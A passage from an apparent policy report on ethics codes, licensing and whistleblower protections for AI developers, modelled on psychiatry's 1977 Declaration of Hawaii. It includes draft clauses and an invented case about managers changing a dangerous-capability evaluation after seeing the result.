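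The comparison with Soviet psychiatrists, who also faced a state that punished refusal, has limits. Semyon Gluzman and Anatoly Koryagin went to prison, while Anthropic lost government business but could publicise its case and sue the government, and it won in one court. The Soviet authorities wanted doctors to certify healthy people as ill, which was always wrong, whereas the Pentagon wanted a general-purpose tool without the supplier's restrictions and might have used it only in acceptable ways. Anthropic is also a company with commercial interests, so its refusals deserve more suspicion than those of a young doctor with nothing to gain.

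The Soviet and US governments both treated an objection as evidence against the objector. Soviet psychiatrists could interpret a dissident's protest as a symptom, and the Pentagon regarded a supplier that might refuse as unreliable. Anthropic, however, could ask independent judges to decide whether its treatment was fair.

Anthropic's stand also doesn't protect its own staff. If the company later accepted military work that one of its engineers thought wrong, she would have no more right to refuse it than an engineer at any other company in California.

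### What a professional body could add

An employee who is worried about a model first needs to know whether she is right and what she may legally disclose. Friends outside the company cannot advise her properly unless she tells them company secrets. American law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. A professional body should therefore employ lawyers to advise her first, and they should warn her, before she describes the danger, that this protection does not apply if the danger is serious but legal.

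IEEE tried a simpler version in 1996, an ethics hotline for engineers, but closed it about a year later amid worries about legal liability. A new service would need insurance and a promise from its leaders to keep it open if threatened with a lawsuit.

Legal fees are the next obstacle. SB 53 lets a court award them to an employee who wins, but she may have to pay a lawyer for years before that, perhaps without a salary or a visa. A fund could lend her the money and recover it if she wins. AI companies should not control the fund, since it would mostly pay for cases against them.

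The body could also judge whether a refusal was justified. IEEE came close to this after the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California dismissed three engineers in 1972. They had warned that its automatic train controls were unsafe and had taken their concerns to a board member. Later that year, a train ran past the end of the track at Fremont and injured several people. When the engineers sued, IEEE told the court that every engineer's contract should include an implied duty to protect the public. The parties settled before the court ruled, and in 1978 IEEE gave the three an award for their service to the public.

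The award came six years after they lost their jobs. A panel would have to work much faster. It could not force a company to hand over evidence or rehire anyone, but a prompt finding could help an engineer persuade a judge or her next employer that she acted responsibly.

In the OpenAI case, for example, a panel of three people trusted by both sides could have read the policies and any surviving messages under a duty of confidentiality. The panel could then have reported, without revealing anything about Astra, whether each researcher had broken a clear rule. If it had sided with OpenAI, the company's staff would have had more reason to believe the verdict than a statement from the press office. If OpenAI had refused to cooperate, the panel could have made the refusal public.

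## Which parts of the psychiatrists' code could AI developers adopt?

The Declaration of Hawaii could supply some of the rules a panel needs to judge whether an engineer was right to refuse an order. But Blomquist wrote it for doctors who treat one patient at a time, and several scholars doubt that a code built on medical ethics can work for AI.

### Can medical ethics work outside medicine?

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many had principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned against celebrating this agreement, arguing that principles work in medicine because doctors have common aims, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong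 accountability. AI development largely lacks all four. Psychiatry is a good test of his argument because in 1977 it was also short of some of these conditions.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Employees of an AI company owe their main duty to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users and the public. But a common aim did not prevent abuse in the Soviet Union, where psychiatrists officially served their patients' health and still locked up healthy people. The aim did make the abuse easier to condemn, because the British psychiatrists who read Bukovsky's documents could ask whether the six people described in them needed treatment, while critics of an AI company have no equally simple question to ask.

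Mittelstadt's point about professional history is weaker. In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, Véliz notes that medical ethics did not fully develop as a discipline until the 1970s, and that hospitals had virtually no ethics committees before then. Under the American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, patients' obedience to the doctor was supposed to be "prompt and implicit". Blomquist wanted to escape this kind of tradition. The Association for Computing Machinery adopted a code of professional conduct in 1972, a year before the American Psychiatric Association published its own.

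Blomquist's readers had all trained as doctors, but people who build AI come from many disciplines. Chiodo (2026) writes in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* that mathematics graduates often become "software engineers" or "analysts", so it is unclear whom a code for mathematicians would bind.

The point about method is stronger, because words such as "fairness" let people agree on a principle while they disagree about what it requires. A bank might call its lending model fair if it approves men and women at the same rate, or if the men and women it approves are equally likely to repay, but it often cannot achieve both. Psychiatrists had similar trouble in 1977 with "psychiatric illness", the phrase guideline 7 depends on.

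In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licences for AI engineers and recommends psychiatry's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* as a model for technical standards in AI. Thousands of experts reviewed research for the manual, tested draft criteria in practice and invited public comment. But psychiatrists adopted their code at the Honolulu congress in 1977, three years before the first edition with explicit criteria for most diagnoses, so a profession can write a code before it has such a manual. A manual would not settle every argument either, since this one listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

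Recent evidence suggests that AI practitioners still lack practical methods for dealing with ethical problems. In focus groups held by Fantus, Li and colleagues (*Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, 2026), people who build medical AI recognised serious ethical problems in their work but lacked the training, resources and institutional mechanisms to address them. They work closer to medicine than almost anyone else in AI, so the rest of the field is unlikely to be better prepared.

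Mittelstadt is also right that AI practitioners face little professional accountability, but psychiatry shows that it matters who holds people to account. Soviet doctors answered to a state that wanted the abuse, which made refusal more dangerous. Since 2019, legislators have made AI companies more accountable but changed little for individual engineers. Mittelstadt would probably approve of the emphasis on companies, because he thought professional codes drew attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical business models. He also suggested licensing people who develop high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He objects to principles without enforcement, and the World Psychiatric Association's experience supports him.

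*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) criticises the borrowing from medicine for a different reason. People who treat the ethics of AI as a new subject write new principles, and may overlook the rules that already apply where they use AI. For example, a company building a tool to advise on compulsory admissions to psychiatric hospitals should start with psychiatry's own rules on consent and appeal. This is good advice for a tool with one purpose, but it helps less with a general-purpose model that people use for medical questions, homework and programming.

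### Proposals for an oath

In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Suskind (2025) calls for AI engineers to take an oath like the one her son recited at a medical school ceremony. She thinks engineers' decisions will shape human health and thinking at least as profoundly as doctors' do.

The precedents are discouraging. In 2002 a researcher named Braus proposed an oath for operations research, the use of mathematics to improve decisions. Chiodo reports that only 75 researchers had signed it by 2009. Chiodo suspects that doctors swear the medical oath because they are already ethical, and that people wrongly assume the oath makes them so. The oath reminds doctors of a large system of training, detailed standards and discipline. Mathematicians have no such system, and no accrediting body to swear an oath to.

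Chiodo still sees some use for a written code. People facing a dilemma would not have to work everything out from scratch, and nobody could tell a court that they had never heard what ethical conduct required. A code could bring these modest benefits even if few people took an oath.

### Proposals for a licence

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development*, want AI practitioners to have a licence they can lose. They describe engineers who discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing this would make it perform worse. Their managers are indifferent and threaten to replace anyone who complains. The threat would be empty if every qualified engineer had to follow the same code, as in Lichtenberg's argument about collective refusal. Strümke and colleagues would therefore require a licence for work on medium- and high-risk systems,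 and have national organisations keep registers.

Strümke and colleagues believe that medicine's codes let doctors refuse unethical work without fear of repercussions, though they admit the system is not foolproof. It can fail badly when the state wants the work done, as it did for the Soviet psychiatrist Semyon Gluzman, who spent seven years in a labour camp. A licence would protect AI developers better against a private employer than against the state, unless the company could move the work abroad or give it to staff who didn't legally need a licence.

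Sharma proposes the most detailed scheme, in which a federal board of practitioners and lay members would decide who needs a licence, set technical and ethical standards, and run tribunals that could fine engineers or revoke their licences. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) adds that people could sue engineers for malpractice. Employers would probably pay for the malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to demand risky work. *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) reports that a law professor at Fordham University, where Sharma teaches, still argues that such a code would help developers resist pressure for profit.

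In an interview on a Fordham blog, Sharma said the main criticisms of the scheme are that the field may be too young for standards, that licences may discourage innovation, and that boards may keep newcomers out to protect their members' incomes. Sharma answered the first by saying that professional standards can allow several schools of thought, as long as each has scientific support from others in the profession. Relying on such support is risky because Snezhnevsky's theory of schizophrenia had plenty of it from Soviet psychiatrists, and a few large AI companies could likewise produce experts to defend whatever they all do.

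Sharma has a better answer to the objection that licensing would hinder innovation. Drug companies can research almost anything but can't sell whatever they like, and a licence could similarly restrict AI products without restricting research. To guard against protectionism, Sharma would fill half the board's seats with people who don't practise AI engineering. Sharma also accepts that American medical boards often lack the money and staff to discipline doctors. A board for AI engineers would face much richer opponents than medical boards do.

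A newer difficulty is that AI now does part of the work that professional licences cover. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) asks what a credential is for when the human judgement it certifies is no longer scarce. One of its suggestions is to make licence holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, even if they were careful. This would make clear who was responsible, but few sensible people would sign for a powerful model on those terms without very generous insurance.

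Another option is to license the AI system instead of its maker. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* describes a proposal that would require a medical AI to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam. The AI would then work under supervision in a clinic before receiving a limited licence, which would expire after a year or two. This could work well for a system with one job, but a general-purpose model would need an exam for each of its thousands of uses.

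### The ten guidelines and their counterparts

The table compares each guideline in the World Psychiatric Association's 1977 text with the closest duty for AI developers.

| Guideline | Duty in 1977 | Nearest counterpart in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serve the patient's best interest and consider the common good | Serve users without seriously harming anyone else | Needs change, because the people at risk are often not the users |
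| 2 | Offer the best therapy available, supervise staff and consult colleagues | Supervise junior staff and AI agents, and seek expert advice | Supervision and advice carry over, but a company does not owe everyone its best model |
| 3 | Base therapy on mutual agreement, and explain any other purpose | Tell people when a system is assessing them for somebody else | Carries over |
| 4 | Explain the condition, the treatment and the alternatives | Explain what a system does unreliably, and offer an alternative for important decisions | Needs change, because engineers rarely meet users |
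| 5 | Do not treat people against their will, except under strict conditions | Do not expose people to serious risks without their agreement | Fails, because nobody can ask everyone at risk |
| 6 | Provide regular review by an independent body | Provide outside review of disputed tests and decisions | Carries over, but the body needs legal powers |
| 7 | Do not maltreat people, and refuse unethical demands | Refuse to falsify tests or approve releases that break the rules | Carries over, but needs legal protection |
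| 8 | Keep patients' secrets | Protect users' conversations and data | Carries over |
| 9 | Get consent for teaching and research | Get consent before training on private data or experimenting on users | Needs change, because of the number of people involved |
| 10 | Let people withdraw, and stop programmes that go wrong | Let users leave, and restrict or withdraw harmful models | Needs change, and fails once a model's weights are public |

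### The missing patient

Suppose a landlord buys an AI system that scores people who apply to rent a flat. The landlord is the user, but the applicants bear the consequences of a wrong score. If most landlords buy the same system, some people may be unable to rent anywhere in the city, which is also a problem for the public. Chiodo describes similar conflicts between a search engine's users, advertisers and owners, and asks which of them a mathematician should serve.

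A profession can have a code of conduct even when the people its work affects are not its clients. As Sharma points out, civil engineers have a code, although a city commissions a bridge and its citizens suffer if it collapses. Psychiatrists don't always work for the person they are seeing either. Guideline 3 requires them to explain this, and guideline 7 requires them to tell patients when they cannot promote their wishes or best interests. A company could adopt both rules by making sure applicants know that the system serves the landlord's interests.

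Information alone won't get a rejected applicant a flat, so some lawyers want stronger duties. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* endorses a remark by the law professor Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." A fiduciary duty would suit a chatbot that gives medical advice, because its users rely on it. It would not help the rejected applicant, and absolute loyalty to users could harm other people, for example if a user is a stalker.

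*From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) looks to public health instead, where officials are responsible for whole populations. One approach from that field, "accountability for reasonableness", concerns how people make decisions. For example, officials who ration a scarce drug should publish their reasons, rely only on reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant, and hear appeals. Somebody should also enforce these requirements. AI companies could decide on releases this way without first agreeing on what is good for humanity, though they would resist publishing reasons that revealed trade secrets.

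The psychiatrists' code puts the patient's interests first. A code for AI practitioners could instead rank three duties: avoiding serious harm to anyone, then serving the interests of users, then serving those of the employer. Some cases would still be hard, such as a model that helps attackers find security flaws as well as it helps defenders. But an engineer could no longer defend a harmful system by saying that the customer was satisfied.

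### Consent

Guideline 5 assumes that the doctor can ask the patient for consent. Chatbot users can at least click a button to agree, although Véliz notes that technology companies often reserve the right to change their terms without notice. A pedestrian cannot agree to the software in a passing driverless car, and no company could ask for consent from everyone a cyberattack might hurt.

When AI companies say that people will eventually be glad of the technology, they come close to presuming later consent, as the Declaration does. They may be right, but this presumption protects nobody if the people who make it also profit from making it.

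Societies usually deal with shared risks through law. A chemical plant, for example, needs a permit to open, and its neighbours can object, but it doesn't need the consent of every household. People can consent to the largest risks of AI only collectively, through a similar legal process, so a professional code cannot provide that consent.

Individual consent still makes sense for private data and experiments. A company that wants to test a more persuasive chatbot on its users, for instance, should tell them and let them decline. Engineers should also ask before training a model on someone's conversations. Timing matters more here than in medicine, because a patient can leave a drug trial halfway through, but engineers cannot easily remove one person's conversations from a trained model.

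### Independent appeal

Véliz wants every technology company to have an ethics committee that can block grossly unethical projects. Each committee would include a technologist, an ethicist, a lawyer, a risk expert and at least one lay member, and members would keep their jobs whatever they recommended. Publicly funded committees would oversee the company ones and take the hardest cases. The public committees matter more, because a company can abolish its own. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside ethics board for AI about a week after forming it.

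The regular review in guideline 6 suits AI well because people at risk from a model usually don't know that a test has gone badly, so they can't complain. But a reviewer of AI models would need more power than the Declaration gave its appeal body. If the reviewer could only advise, a company could start selling a model before the review was finished.

### Refusing to cooperate

Guideline 7 needs hardly any rewording for engineers, but somebody has to decide how much it covers. Sharma imagines the whole profession refusing to build facial recognition for the police because it is too inaccurate. Many people would welcome that, but voters never chose AI engineers to decide what equipment the police may use, and an organised boycott might break antitrust law.

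A duty to refuse is easier to defend when it concerns things that engineers vouch for, such as test results and safety approvals. Nobody has a legitimate interest in a false test result, whatever they think of the police. Engineers could still decline other work for reasons of conscience, but the code would not require their colleagues to do the same.

### Stopping a programme

A company can switch off a model within minutes if it runs on the company's own computers. Doing so may cause harm if a hospital depends on the model, just as suddenly stopping a drug can harm a patient. The duty should therefore allow a company to restrict a model or withdraw it gradually. Once the company has published the weights, it can do neither, so it has to decide before publishing them.

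Engineers also cannot foresee every reason to stop. Chiodo observes that moral problems in mathematical work often become obvious only after people start using it. For example, few had thought about the mathematics of targeted political advertising before the firm Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. But a team can make the Declaration's vague duty more precise by agreeing in advance on some measurable conditions, and on who will act when these are met and how quickly.

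### Eight draft clauses

The clauses below are examples written for this report, and no society or company has adopted them. An "outside reviewer" is a person or body that the company neither appoints nor pays directly.

| Clause | Duty | Evidence of a breach | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People at risk | Before testing starts, record who could suffer serious harm, including people who will never use the system | No dated record, or one that omits a group the practitioner knew about | A professional panel with lay members |
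| 2. Consent | Do not train on private conversations or run risky experiments on users without their informed consent | Data or experiment logs with no matching consent | The privacy regulator |
| 3. Honest results | Report every safety result as first recorded, and add any correction separately | A report that differs from the original log | The professional panel |
| 4. Fixed tests | Do not change a test or threshold after seeing the result unless the outside reviewer agrees | A later change in the test's version history, with no agreement on file | The outside reviewer |
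| 5. Refusal | Refuse in writing to approve a release that breaks the company's published safety rules | The practitioner's approval of a model whose recorded result crosses the threshold | The professional panel |
| 6. Appeal | Send a disputed result to the outside reviewer, and do not release the model before the ruling | A release date earlier than the ruling | The regulator |
| 7. Stopping | When a system meets an agreed stop condition, restrict it, or within 24 hours tell someone who can | Monitoring logs that show the condition but no timely action or report | The regulator |
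| 8. Reprisals | Do not dismiss, demote or sideline a colleague for following these clauses | A penalty soon after an objection, with no earlier record of another reason | An employment tribunal or court |

### An invented case

Lena tests models at a large AI company. The company's published safety framework requires extra safeguards before release if a model succeeds in more than 20 of 100 simulated cyberattacks. The new model succeeds in 26. Her managers find in the logs that in eight of the successful attacks, someone had accidentally left a password where the model could read it. They remove those eight, record the result as 18, classify the model as below the threshold, and ask Lena to approve the release without the extra safeguards.

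The managers may be right, since an attack that succeeds only because of a mistake in the test doesn't show that the model has the skill being tested. But they looked for mistakes only in the attacks that succeeded. If a broken tool made the model fail in five others, those failures wrongly lowered the original score.

Under clause 3, Lena reports 26 and the managers add their explanation next to it, but they cannot replace the number. The test plan did not say when to discard an attack, so the managers have changed the test after seeing the result. Clause 4 requires the outside reviewer's agreement for this, and they don't have it. Lena therefore refuses in writing to approve the release, as clause 5 requires, and sends the dispute to the reviewer under clause 6.

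The reviewer removes the passwords, repairs any broken tools and repeats the affected attacks. If the other results stay the same, the model crosses the threshold if it succeeds in at least three of these eight attacks, raising its total from 18 to at least 21. This might take a few days, and the company has to wait. If it releases the model anyway, Lena cannot withdraw it herself, but she can give the regulator two dates that prove the breach. If her managers then move her to a dull job in another department, a court can examine the timing under clause 8.

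Without the outside reviewer, the managers could truthfully say that they add extra safeguards before releasing any model they have classified as above the threshold. But because they would control the test, they could avoid the rule by classifying a model as below the threshold. General Grigorenko's doctors were protected in the same way by their control of the diagnosis.

The clauses also don't guard against a weak test. Suppose the company had made the test easy to pass, or had given the model poor tools, and the model had succeeded in only 12 attacks. Lena would have honestly reported 12, nobody would have disputed it, and the reviewer would never have seen the model. An outside reviewer who had learned the same methods at the same company might not notice the weakness either, just as an honest psychiatrist from Snezhnevsky's school might have confirmed a colleague's diagnosis. Reviewers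 therefore need the right to run their own tests, including on models that have passed.

### Three ways to enforce the clauses

A voluntary society could adopt the clauses within months. It would need members, money for lawyers and investigators, and enough prestige for employers to care about its findings. It could advise Lena and declare that she had acted properly. But her managers might not be members, the company could withhold the logs from the panel, and nobody could delay the release. The main drawback would be false reassurance, because a company could advertise its staff's membership while ignoring the panel. Open research and small firms would hardly suffer, since anyone who found the rules too burdensome could stay out.

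Licensing AI engineers would require a statute, a legal definition of AI engineering, a register, and tribunals with the power to demand evidence. Lena could then tell her managers that signing might end her career. Her managers could face the same penalty only if the law also licensed people who approve releases without building anything.

The main drawback of licences is that they keep people out of the field, and the requirements tend to grow. Sharma cites a finding that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma would exempt academic and open-source work because it does not produce systems for the public. But anyone can download an open model and turn it into a product, so a company could avoid the licence by publishing its model's weights. Without the exemption, a student in Nairobi might need an American licence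 to fix a bug in an open-source program. Licensing only the people who approve releases of the most capable models would avoid most of this harm.

Duties on companies would need a regulator with technical staff, access to original test results and the power to delay a release. Only this design would make clause 6 properly enforceable, since the regulator could order the company to wait until the tests had been repeated. This design would do less about a dishonest manager, who could move to another company after the fine.

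It would also bring paperwork, which would burden a company with 20 employees more than one with 5,000. Strümke and colleagues expect legislation to hurt small businesses more than large ones, although the compulsory licence they propose would also require legislation. Sharma fears that licensing companies or products would strengthen the firms that already dominate the market. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California does from its strictest duties, but a small firm may still build a dangerous model. Open research would suffer most from a version that made whoever publishes a model liable for everything strangers do with it. Universities might then stop publishing even the models that outside researchers need to study safety.

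Legislators could combine duties on companies with a small register of the people who sign safety reports. Companies would have to submit disputed results to outside review, and a tribunal could remove anyone who falsified a report from the register. Academics and volunteers would need to register only if they released a model above the same capability threshold that applies to companies. Someone independent would also have to test whether a model exceeds that threshold.
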